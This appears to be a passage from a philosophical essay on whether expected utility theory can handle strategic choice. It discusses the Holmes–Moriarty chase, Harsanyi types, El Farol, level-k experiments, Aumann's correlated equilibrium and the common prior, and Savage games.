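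In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by towards Dover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that each man takes the action to which their theory assigns the higher probability. But they thought the story a little misleading, because Holmes wins completely even though the odds favor Moriarty.

This solution answers Morgenstern's complaint that the other man would have to foresee any decision that broke the chain. Moriarty can know that Holmes goes to Dover with probability 2/5 and be no better off, as long as he cannot foresee the outcome of the draw. Different probabilities would not protect Holmes in this way. If both men tossed fair coins, Moriarty would catch Holmes half the time, but Holmes would escape to the Continent more often than under the solution, so his expected payoff would be −37.5, slightly better than −40. But if Moriarty knew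 about Holmes's coin, he would go to Dover, and Holmes's expected payoff would fall to −50.

As in matching pennies, if Holmes expects Moriarty to randomise as recommended, all his options are worth −40, so expected utility gives him no reason to prefer this mixture. If he expects anything else, he has a reason not to mix. Suppose he is 70% confident that Moriarty is going to Dover. Canterbury is then worth −30 and Dover −55, so he should get off at Canterbury. The mixture would be worth 10 points less on average.

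Von Neumann's rule needs a different defense. Sakai (2022), in *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors*, points out that the rule assumes players put safety first. Each player picks the strategy with the highest security level, which is Sakai's term for the least that a strategy can bring. Both of Holmes's unmixed choices have a security level of −100, and mixing raises it to −40. Sakai considers the assumption debatable. It makes most sense for a player who thinks his opponent can predict his strategy, and much less for one with good evidence that his opponent is careless.

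### Packing the regress into types

To maximise expected utility, Holmes still needs a credence for where Moriarty will go, and to form one he has to consider what Moriarty expects. Game theorists describe his state of mind as a *hierarchy of beliefs*. His first-order belief assigns a probability to each of Moriarty's acts. His second-order belief is a joint probability over Moriarty's acts and Moriarty's first-order beliefs, his third-order belief adds Moriarty's second-order beliefs, and so on without end.

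The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that Holmes needs probabilities for combinations of an act and a belief to judge whether Moriarty is rational. Suppose Holmes thinks Moriarty is equally likely to go to either station, and also equally likely to expect him at either. Moriarty might still always go where he expects Holmes to be, or always go to the other station, so these two beliefs don't tell Holmes whether Moriarty is rational.

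Even with only two acts, these objects soon become unwieldy. A first-order belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a second-order belief is already a probability distribution over a continuum. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing the levels out. He gave each player a set of possible *types*, and defined a type by a single probability distribution over the other players' acts and types. Types refer to types, so the higher levels follow automatically. Four types are enough to hold the whole of Morgenstern's chain:

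| Type | What he is certain of | His best response |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes 1 | He faces Moriarty 1, who is going to Dover | Get off at Canterbury |
| Moriarty 1 | He faces Holmes 2, who is staying on to Dover | Go to Dover |
| Holmes 2 | He faces Moriarty 2, who is stopping at Canterbury | Stay on to Dover |
| Moriarty 2 | He faces Holmes 1, who is getting off at Canterbury | Stop at Canterbury |

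Following the references from one type to the next shows what Holmes 1 believes at any level. He is certain that Moriarty is going to Dover, that Moriarty is certain that Holmes will be there, and that Moriarty is certain that Holmes expects him at Canterbury. After four steps the references return to Holmes 1 and repeat. Types can also be uncertain. A Holmes who assigns 70% probability to facing Moriarty 1 and 30% to facing Moriarty 2 has the credences that made Canterbury worth −30 in the earlier example.

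Every type in the table chooses a best response to his beliefs. Each is also certain that the other man does so, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on at every level. Yet in every pairing of a Holmes with a Moriarty, one of the two is wrong about the other. When Holmes 1 meets Moriarty 1, as in the story, Moriarty is mistaken. Each type has a definite credence and a definite best act, so the endless hierarchy of beliefs does not prevent him from calculating expected utility. But rationality at every level is compatible with all four outcomes, so Holmes cannot infer from it which type he ought to be.

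A small table also leaves out many possible states of mind. This one has no Moriarty who is unsure where Holmes is going, and the model assumes it is obvious to both men that no such Moriarty exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every finite model makes some such assumption. An analyst can justify it by pointing to shared history or convention, but it still adds a claim about the players' beliefs to the rules of the game.

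In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that, when beliefs are probabilities, one structure can contain every other. They started from all the *coherent* hierarchies, those whose levels agree wherever they overlap. For example, if Holmes's second-order belief implies a 70% chance that Moriarty goes to Dover, his first-order belief must also be 70%. In the resulting structure, each type of Holmes corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over Moriarty's acts and types, and each such distribution corresponds to a type of Holmes. The same holds for Moriarty. The set of types is therefore a kind of fixed point, because forming all the probability distributions over the acts and types gives back the same set of types.

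Such a set can exist, even though a set always has more subsets than members, because the rules that tie together the probabilities of different sets limit how many standard probability distributions there are. Logicians have shown that no comparable universal structure exists for models in which players know things or consider them possible without assigning probabilities, with some qualifications about the language used to describe the players' knowledge.

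### A belief that no model can contain

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler (2006) found a more specific limit. They say that a player *assumes* something when it is her strongest belief, the one that implies everything else she believes. Their example concerns two players, Ann and Bob:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

This tangled state of mind leads to a problem, although it sounds ordinary. Let C be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". In the example, Ann believes that C is what Bob assumes. The argument also relies on Ann's beliefs being consistent and on her being aware of what she does and does not believe.

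Suppose C is true. Ann is aware of her own belief, so she believes that C is true. She also believes that C is Bob's assumption, so she believes that his assumption is right, which contradicts C.

Suppose instead that C is false. Then Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware that she lacks this belief, so she believes that C is false. She also thinks that Bob assumes C, so she believes that his assumption is wrong. But C is the claim that she believes this, so C is true.

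Nobody can be in the state of mind that the example describes. Brandenburger and Keisler turned this argument into a theorem about models in which each type of one player considers some set of the other player's types possible. Such a model is complete for a collection of conditions if, for each condition on Bob's types, some type of Ann considers possible exactly the types that meet it, and likewise with the players swapped. They proved that no model is complete for all the conditions that can be stated in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "not", "all" and "some", when that language can refer to the players' beliefs.

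The theorem does not contradict Mertens and Zamir, whose structure contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities but need not contain a type for each condition one can describe. The theorem also depends on how much the players can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mariotti, Meier and Piccione built a complete structure in 2005 by allowing only conditions that pick out *compact* sets, which, roughly speaking, are bounded and include their edges. The paradox requires describing a belief as wrong, which this restriction usually prevents because the cases in which a compact condition fails do not usually form a compact set.

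This limits what Savage called a state of the world. A state was supposed to include everything relevant, and what Bob believes about Ann is relevant to her choice. Ann's list of states can cover every probability Bob might assign, but not every assumption he might make about her that she can describe. In practice she may never need the ones that are left out.

### When the players are programs

Types describe the beliefs that players already have, but not how a player could compute them. The regress returns in a more literal form when players try to do so. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each write a program to choose a station, and that each program can read the other. Holmes's program runs Moriarty's to find out which station it picks, then picks the other one. Moriarty's program runs Holmes's and picks the station that Holmes's picks. Holmes's program can't finish until Moriarty's does,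 but Moriarty's must first run Holmes's, which must run Moriarty's again, and so on, so neither program ever produces an answer.

The regress arises because a program that runs another one to the end takes longer than the program it runs, and two programs cannot each take longer than the other. It does not depend on the conflict between the two men. If the two friends who want to meet each write a program that simulates the other and picks the same station, their programs also run forever, although two consistent outcomes exist.

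One remedy is to limit the depth of the simulations. Holmes's program might simulate Moriarty simulating Holmes, and use a default guess for what the innermost Holmes does. The program will then halt, but its prediction is only as good as the default. Another remedy is for programs to stop simulating at random, with a small probability at each level, which lets them simulate each other and still halt.

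A player can also set out to defeat a predictor. Suppose that someone offers a program, P, that takes any other program and predicts which station it will choose. Holmes writes a program, D, that does three things:

1. It asks P which station D will choose.
2. If P answers "Dover", D chooses Canterbury.
3. If P answers "Canterbury", D chooses Dover.

Whatever P answers about D is wrong. P can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, and then it has failed to predict D. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. The argument also applies to a program that forecasts an economy, if traders can run it themselves and want to prove it wrong.

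The proof depends on D being able to consult P. If D cannot consult the predictor, a faster machine can run D and correctly report the result to anyone except D. The being in Newcomb's problem is therefore logically possible, provided that it does not announce its prediction to someone determined to falsify it. The proof also requires the predictor to give a definite answer, so it does not rule out predictors that may randomise, such as the idealised devices called reflective oracles.

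### A bar that is only pleasant when it is not full

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a version of the regress with many players, based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with live music on Thursdays. Suppose that 100 people each decide independently whether to go, and that the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. Each person will go if they expect fewer than 60 people to be there, and otherwise stay at home.

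In the El Farol problem, a forecast that everyone shares will prove false because everyone acts on it. Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, quotes Arthur's summary: "If all believe few will go, all will go." If they all believe that most will go, nobody will. Arthur concluded that there was no correct model for them to deduce. What each person should expect depends on which models the others use, and past attendance fits many models equally well.

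In Arthur's simulations, people reasoned from experience instead. He gave each of them several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person acted on whichever of her rules had been most accurate recently. Attendance never settled down, but it averaged about 60, because whenever too many people relied on rules that predicted a quiet evening, the bar filled up and people became less likely to use those rules.

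Böhm objects that correct or nearly correct forecasts do exist, and that Arthur's agents look for them among the wrong kinds of rule. In his model, people compare how much they would enjoy the bar at a given attendance with the value of staying at home. At some level of attendance, the two are equally good. If everyone expects exactly that level every week, everyone is indifferent, so any number of them may go without anyone making a mistake, including a number within one person of the forecast.

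This shows that an accurate forecast is consistent with everyone choosing a best response, which Arthur had seemed to deny, but not that the forecast would come true. When all 100 people are indifferent, an attendance of 0 or 100 is as rational as one of 59, and their preferences don't ensure that 59 go. Holmes had the same difficulty with his probability of 2/5. Böhm also shows that if an empty bar is worse than staying at home, a forecast of zero is accurate every week. Everyone expects the bar to be empty, so nobody goes, and they all miss an evening they would have liked.

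The game has Nash equilibria in which the bar is not too crowded. If exactly 59 people go, none of them regrets it, and any of the other 41 would make the bar too crowded by joining them. But people who are all alike and reason alike cannot work out which of them belong to the 59. If a good evening is as much better than staying home as a crowded one is worse, they could each go with a probability of about 59%, but they would then be indifferent again between going and staying home.

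Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that everyone tolerates the same size of crowd. Suppose one person tolerates a crowd of 1, another a crowd of 2, and so on up to 100, and that each goes if the forecast is within her limit. A published forecast of 50 then brings 51 people, which is close enough for most purposes. Attendance no longer jumps from everyone to no one as the forecast rises, so the fixed-point argument for public forecasts nearly works.

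### How many steps do people take?

People deciding whether to go to a bar eventually stop reasoning about each other. In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel measured how far people take this kind of reasoning. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the group's average won a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so a number above 67 is never a sensible choice. If nobody chooses more than 67, a number above 45 isn't sensible either. Repeating this argument rules out every number except 0, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

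In the first round, the average was about 37, so the target was about 24. Choices clustered near 33 and 22, the numbers you get by taking two thirds of 50, the average of random choices, once or twice. When Nagel changed the fraction to one half, the average fell to about 27. Over four rounds, choices moved towards 0 as people saw the results.

Patterns like this led to *level-k* models. A level-0 player chooses at random or follows some obvious rule, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In most experiments, levels 1 and 2 are the most common. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of players from all the lower levels. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted many games.

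Stopping early can be rational. Someone who reasoned to 0 in Nagel's first round would have lost to someone who chose 25. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the same game for readers of the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average was about 19 and the winning number was 13. The best number of steps is one more than the other players take, and a player can't work out how many they will take from the rules alone.

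A level-k player ends the regress by supposing that everyone else thinks less deeply than she does, so when two level-2 players meet, both are wrong. How much this matters depends on the game. In the guessing game, a mistake of one level changes the best number by a modest amount. In the Holmes case, it can reverse the best choice. If the obvious act for Moriarty is to go to Dover, a level-1 Holmes gets off at Canterbury, expecting a level-0 Moriarty to travel on. A level-2 Moriarty predicts this and stops at Canterbury too.

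Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002) studied whether people adjust their depth of reasoning to their opponent. In their matrix games, two players took turns deciding whether to stay in the current cell of a two-by-two table or move to the next. Each cell held a payoff for each player. Some opponents looked only at the next cell, while others also considered what the participant would do there. Participants mostly began by expecting the short-sighted kind. Those who faced the more thoughtful kind changed their expectations only gradually, and some never did.

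People may reason differently in a richer setting. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008), 69 people played a negotiation game in which each player needed colored chips to move a piece towards a goal on a board. In each game, two proposers offered to trade chips with a responder, who could accept at most one offer. The proposers could see the responder's chips but not each other's, so each had some reason to guess what her rival needed and would offer.

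Ficici and Pfeffer built four models of how a proposer chooses an offer, fitted them to the human data, and tested them on held-out decisions. The percentages below, computed from the fit they report, are the geometric mean of the probability each model assigned to the offer a person actually made, usually out of several dozen distinct possible offers.

| What the proposer thinks about | Same group of people | New group |
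|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random guess) | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Only her own options | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Also how the responder will react | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Also what her rival will offer | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Also what her rival thinks about her | 6.4% | 5.5% |

Adding the rival to the model improved the fit for the same group by a statistically significant amount, but adding the rival's thoughts about the proposer did not. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of levels. Training the deepest model would have taken so much that Ficici and Pfeffer reused a simpler model's settings instead. This may have put the deepest model at a disadvantage, although further training had not improved the model one level below, which started from the same settings.

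They then let computer agents play as proposers against 59 new people. One agent made the offer that its model predicted was most likely from a human who thinks about both the responder and the rival. Over 45 games, responders accepted about 26 of its offers and it gained 1,739 points, slightly more than the human proposers' 1,693. Another agent reasoned about the other players in the same way but chose the offer with the highest expected gain. Responders accepted only about 15 of its offers, and it gained 1,575 points. Its model overestimated how likely responders were to accept greedy offers, so maximising expected utility led it to choose the offers for which the model's predictions were most wrong.

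## Can another player's choice be treated as a state of nature?

Harsanyi's types give every possible Holmes a definite credence about Moriarty, but they do not determine which credence Holmes should have. The simplest way to rescue expected utility theory is to say that Holmes should estimate what Moriarty will do from whatever evidence he has, just as he would estimate the chance of rain, and then take the act with the highest expected utility.

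Kadane and Larkey (1982) defended this view in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. As Levi (1998) restates their argument in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player can use expected utility theory to decide how to act given her credences about the others, but no principle of rationality determines what those credences should be. Whether the others are rational, and whether they think she is, are questions of fact that she should answer with evidence, such as how these people have played before. For predicting behavior, Kadane and Larkey recommended cognitive psychology over *solution concepts*, which are rules, such as Nash equilibrium, for picking out the rational outcomes of a game. They accepted that rational players might not reach a Nash equilibrium. On their view, it matters a great deal whether the game is repeated, but little how many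 players there are or whether one player's gain is another's loss.

Replying in the same journal, Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that Kadane and Larkey were discarding important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. A solution concept is meant to express mathematically what follows from that information. He thought a solution concept could also help players who doubt each other's rationality to form reasonable expectations.

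How much the information is worth depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who knows that her partner is rational in the causal sense can be certain that he will confess. It is worth much less in the Stag Hunt, which Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, use to illustrate the problem:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
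| Player 1: B | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 1's credence that player 2 will choose A is q, then A is worth 3q to her and B is worth 1 + q, so she should choose A when q is above one half. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria. Knowing that player 2 is rational does not help her choose between them, because he faces the same question about her. Kadane and Larkey could also reply that their approach discards no information, since a player who has evidence that her opponent is rational should use it like any other evidence. In Nagel's guessing game, the evidence would have suggested that opponents were not rational.

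### Bets that change the game

Savage derives an agent's credences from her preferences among acts, including bets on any event she might be unsure about. For example, her credence in rain is 70% when she is indifferent between getting a dollar if it rains and having an objective 70% chance of getting a dollar.

Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that this test fails when the event is an opponent's choice. A bet on rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but letting a player bet on her opponent's choice changes her incentives, and an opponent who knows about the bet may act differently because of it. They give an example, due to Sergiu Hart, in which the row player first gets a side bet that pays her 8 if the column player chooses left, and the column player then gets one that pays him 8 if she chooses top.

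| Outcome | Original game | With her bet | With both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1, 1 | 9, 1 | 9, 9 |
| Top, right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

In the original game, one would expect the players to choose bottom and right, which gives them 7 each. With both bets in place, top and left gives them 9 each, and a well-known theory of how players select among equilibria predicts that outcome. The bets do not change the Nash equilibria, but they change which one the players are likely to reach. A bet meant to measure the row player's credence about the column player's choice therefore also changes what the column player is likely to choose.

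Marco Mariotti had already reached a more radical conclusion in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* (1995). He argues that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. Ordering requires an agent to rank all acts consistently, and dominance requires her to prefer an act that does better in every state. He traces the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself, and concludes that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory".

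These axioms are mild, but a made-up game shows how one of them, ordering, can fail. Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob: x | Bob: y | Bob: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Ann: C | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose we try to discover Ann's ranking of acts by offering her two at a time, and Bob knows which two she has. Assume only that neither of them ever picks an act when another available act is better no matter what the other person does, and that Ann knows this about Bob.

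- If Ann has A and B, then y is better for Bob than z against either, so he won't play z. Against x and y, A is always better for Ann than B. She picks A.
- If she has B and C, then z is better for Bob than x, so he won't play x. Against y and z, B is always better than C. She picks B.
- If she has C and A, then x is better for Bob than y, so he won't play y. Against x and z, C is always better than A. She picks C.

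Ann picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking fits her choices.

Dominance has a similar problem. Suppose act f gives Ann 4 if Bob goes left and 1 if he goes right, while act g gives her 3 and 0. Act f is better by 1 whichever way Bob goes. But if Bob does best by going right against f and left against g, Ann gets 3 when g is her only act and 1 when f is her only act, so she would benefit from giving up f before the game starts.

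These examples do less damage to expected utility theory than they seem to. Ann's choices are cyclic because each pair of acts puts her in a different game, in which she has reason to expect something different from Bob. Within any one game, she has a single credence for each of x, y and z. These give each of her acts one expected utility, so her preferences among them can't be cyclic. Similarly, f is worth exactly 1 more than g as long as Bob's probabilities stay fixed. But those probabilities don't stay fixed when we vary the acts on offer. Savage's derivation assumes that they do, because it needs preferences among a huge range of acts, most of which the agent doesn't have. Mariotti's complaint is therefore a good objection to deriving a player's credences from her choices in Savage's way, but it doesn't show that she can't have credences about her opponent or that she shouldn't act on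 them.

Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996) is one of two attempts to repair the derivation. Following a suggestion by Pierpaolo Battigalli, Hammond imagines an exact copy of the player who stays out of the game but can bet on how the others will play it. The copy's bets affect nobody else's payoffs and the other players do not see them, so those players have no reason to change what they do. The copy can therefore face every choice that Savage's method requires. Since the copy and the player are exactly alike, Hammond concludes that the player should maximise expected utility with the copy's credences.

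The device suits the causal formula better than the evidential one. The copy is a spectator with one credence for each thing the others might do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike, an evidential reasoner needs two credences that her partner will keep silent, one if she keeps silent herself and one if she confesses. The copy makes no choice, so its single credence that the partner will keep silent cannot supply both.

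Aumann and Dreze need no copy or new bets, because they use only the strategies that the player really has. They suppose that she can compare playing a given strategy with receiving one of the game's outcomes or a lottery over them. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wants the coins to match. If she is indifferent between showing heads and a lottery with a 70% chance of winning a penny and a 30% chance of losing one, her credence that player 2 will show heads must be 70%. Aumann and Dreze prove that such credences exist whenever her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a form of dominance. Their premises include both ordering and dominance, which supports the view that Mariotti's two axioms are safe within a single game.

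This repair may not give a player unique credences, since two of her opponent's strategies may have the same results whatever she does, but the expected utility of each of her options is unique. We also can't observe all the preferences that the theorem requires. To find out which of two strategies a player prefers, we would have to remove the others, which would change the game. Aumann and Dreze reply that physicists can't observe mass or force directly either, and that a theory needs observable consequences more than observable starting points. This defense is reasonable, but it gives up much of the appeal of Savage's approach, which was that we could learn what a person believes from their choices alone.

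### Correlated equilibrium

If players may have credences about each other, Harsanyi's demand that they choose those credences rationally still applies. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to meet this demand without assuming an equilibrium in advance. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on.

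| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own move. If the mediator tells Ann to drive on, she knows that Bob will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. If the mediator tells her to swerve, Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Obeying is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and driving on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. She does best to obey in both cases, and so does Bob. Each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 before hearing the advice, and no Nash equilibrium or lottery over Nash equilibria gives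 both drivers that much.

This arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*. Let p(a, b) be the probability that Ann does a while Bob does b, and let u be Ann's utility. The condition for Ann is that, for every act a and every alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over Bob's acts b. In words, whenever she receives the advice to do a, she cannot gain on average by doing a′ instead. The same must hold for Bob. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' acts are statistically independent.

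Aumann's theorem requires no mediator. He starts with a set of states, each describing everything that any player might be uncertain about, including every player's act. Each player has some information about which state is true, and always knows his or her own act. All the players start from the same probability distribution over the states, called a *common prior*, and update it on their own information. If every player maximises expected utility in every state, the probabilities of the combinations of acts form a correlated equilibrium.

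Whenever Ann does a, it is at least as good as a′ given her information. Averaging these comparisons over the states in which she does a, with each weighted by its probability, proves the inequality above.

In the chicken example, we can replace the mediator with three equally likely states, in which both drivers swerve, only Ann does, or only Bob does. Each driver knows only his or her own intention. Nobody gives advice or tosses a coin. The probabilities describe what the drivers do not know about each other. Aumann reads mixed strategies in the same way, so a mixture can describe players who never randomise. In matching pennies, each player knows which face she will show, and the probability of one half is her opponent's credence that she will show heads.

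Putting acts into the states raises a worry, because Ann's own act becomes evidence about Bob's. Given that she swerves, there is an even chance that he does, but given that she drives on, he certainly swerves. If she applied the evidential formula to these figures, driving on would be worth 7 and swerving only 4, so she would always drive on. Aumann answers that the states describe the game as an outside observer sees it. Ann does not learn about Bob from her own choice, but from the information that leads her to make it. If that information makes it an even chance that Bob will swerve, it still does while she considers driving on, which is therefore worth 3.5. (Whether she can have credences about her own act while she is still deciding is a further dispute.)

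### The common prior

Aumann described the common prior as the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, which holds that a rational agent has a credence for everything, including other people's choices. He defended it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Economists already assume a common prior in most of their models, often without saying so.

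Much less follows without a common prior. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game. The table lists what the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and left guarantees that the column player loses no more than 1. These are their only optimal strategies in von Neumann's sense. But if their priors differ, each can believe that she has a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9. Both then avoid these strategies, and each expects to gain 3, even though their gains must sum to zero. More generally, if neither player in a two-player game has an act that is never better and sometimes worse than another, rational players with different priors can give every outcome a positive probability.

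So most of the restrictions on what players may believe come from the common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, treats Aumann's conclusion as depending on this controversial assumption. The assumption is most plausible for people with a long shared history, whose disagreements we can trace to different information. It is harder to defend for two strangers who meet once. Someone who rejects it is left with a position close to Kadane and Larkey's, in which rationality rules out some credences and evidence has to decide among the others.

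Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, argue that the payoff a player should expect depends on her beliefs about the other players as well as on the rules of the game. They call her expectation rational if the players have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

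When one player's gain is the other's loss, this leaves only the value that von Neumann calculated, so Holmes should expect −40 and Moriarty 40. A common prior also rules out the four types that represented Morgenstern's chain of reasoning, which assuming rationality at every level did not rule out. Holmes 1 was certain of facing Moriarty 1, while Moriarty 1 was certain of facing Holmes 2. If a common prior gave the meeting of Holmes 1 and Moriarty 1 a positive probability, Moriarty 1 could not be certain of facing Holmes 2. If it gave that meeting zero probability, Holmes 1 could not be certain of facing Moriarty 1.

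Other games allow a range of rational expectations. A driver in the game of chicken may rationally expect as little as 2, if she is sure that the other driver will drive on, or as much as 7, if she is sure that he will swerve. Aumann and Dreze show that one can find a player's whole range by listing each of her strategies twice in the table and finding the correlated equilibria of the enlarged game. The duplicates make it possible to distinguish cases where different evidence leads to the same act. For example, a driver may swerve because she is certain that the other will not, and expect 2, or because she thinks there is an even chance that he will, and expect 4.

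### Objections to Aumann's derivation

Aumann's model may not seem to help a player who wants advice on what to choose, because its states already include her choice and her credences come from a distribution over those states. Larrouy and Lecouteux argue that this reverses the order of deliberation. A player should reach her choice from her beliefs, but here the theorist derives her beliefs from an outcome that already includes her choice. Following Levi, they call such deliberation "vacuous".

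The objection is fair if we read the theorem as a procedure for making decisions. Aumann presents it as a description of what an outside observer would find among players who are all rational, and it does constrain them. For example, no common prior could have both drivers sure of driving on. But players in the Stag Hunt can't use it to choose between A and B.

Larrouy and Lecouteux use psychology to fill the gap, as Kadane and Larkey recommended. They suggest that a player predicts her opponent's choice by imagining what she would decide in his position. She then adjusts her beliefs until they are consistent with his being rational too. People who do this make mistakes because they tend to overestimate how similar others are to them. They may also come to believe that the other player's choice varies with their own, in which case the resulting acts need not form a correlated equilibrium.

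Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes the comparison central to the theorem. When Ann considers doing a′ instead of a, the model holds Bob's strategy fixed, as though he had finished deliberating and she had not. Frahm argues that this makes sense if the players have only beliefs about each other's strategies. If they know each other's strategies, he thinks, each choice may depend on the other, and Aumann's model does not distinguish the two situations. Frahm extends the model to distinguish them and finds that both mutual confession and mutual silence can then be rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual silence is never a correlated equilibrium, because confessing is better whatever the other suspect does.

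A suspect who believes that her partner will do whatever she does expects a shorter sentence if she keeps silent, but a causal decision theorist will still tell her to confess. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, and Frahm's model does not resolve it. His argument does show that Aumann went too far in calling correlated equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view, because it follows only if players keep their credences about each other fixed while they compare their own acts.

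### Savage games

All these theories try to fit the opponent's choice into a framework that Savage designed for one person. *Savage games* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2016) rebuilds the framework for several people. It keeps Savage's states for things that no player chooses, such as the weather or a player's private feelings. A player's strategy is a Savage act, which specifies what she will do in each state, and her action can depend only on what she can observe. The opponent's strategy is part of a *strategy profile*, a combination of one strategy for each player, rather than a state. Each player has preferences over these profiles.

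They illustrate this with a sequel to Savage's omelet. Leonard has broken five good eggs into a bowl when the doorbell rings, and his roommate Jimmie takes over the sixth. The caller may be their landlord or Jane, whom Leonard likes. Jimmie has to decide whether to break the egg into the bowl or a saucer, and if the caller is Jane, Leonard has to decide whether to invite her to share the omelet. There are eight states, because the egg may be good or rotten, the caller may be Jane or the landlord, and Jimmie may be happy about the romance or envious of it. Jimmie knows only his own feelings when he chooses, so he has four strategies, such as "use the bowl if envious and the saucer if happy". Leonard has two, since he would never invite the landlord.

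Finding a Nash equilibrium requires Jimmie to rank his four strategies for each of Leonard's two, and Leonard to rank his two for each of Jimmie's four. Jimmie never has to say whether he would rather Leonard invited Jane, because Leonard makes that choice. This avoids the problem with bets on an opponent, since neither player needs preferences among imaginary strategies that pay off according to what the other does. The players don't need numerical utilities or probabilities either, and the framework allows for people who dislike gambling on unknown odds.

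The existence of an equilibrium does require assumptions about preferences. Grant and colleagues use versions of two of Savage's postulates, applied to each player's preferences while the others' strategies stay fixed:

- The sure-thing principle: if two strategies have the same results in some states, those states make no difference to which strategy is better.
- Small-event continuity: roughly, one can divide the states into events so small that changing the results in any one of them never reverses a strict preference. This is why Savage's proof needs infinitely many states, and the eight in the omelet story would be too few.

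The sure-thing principle can partly replace the randomising that Nash used. It implies that if two strategies are both best responses, so is one that follows the first in some states and the second in the rest. A player in matching pennies who is indifferent between heads and tails can therefore let her choice depend on something that only she observes, without a coin or stated odds.

Grant and colleagues say that they do not explain how players come to know each other's strategies, or how anyone could observe the preferences they assume. In their equilibrium, Jimmie may be unsure who is at the door, but he takes as given what Leonard would do in each case. He can use the theory to check whether a pair of plans is stable, but not to find out which plan Leonard has.

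## Can you assign probabilities to your own choice while making it?

A player who treats an opponent's choice as a state needs a credence for it. If the opponent is trying to predict him, that credence is tied to another one, about what he himself will do. Take player 2 in matching pennies, who wants the coins to differ, and suppose that his opponent foresees his choice 90% of the time, whichever face he shows. Let a be his credence that he will show heads. His credence h that she will show heads must then be

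h = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If he is 66% confident that her coin is heads, he must be 70% confident that his own will be heads. So if he can't assign a probability to his own choice while he is making it, he can't assign one to her coin either, and he can't calculate the causal expected utility of either act.

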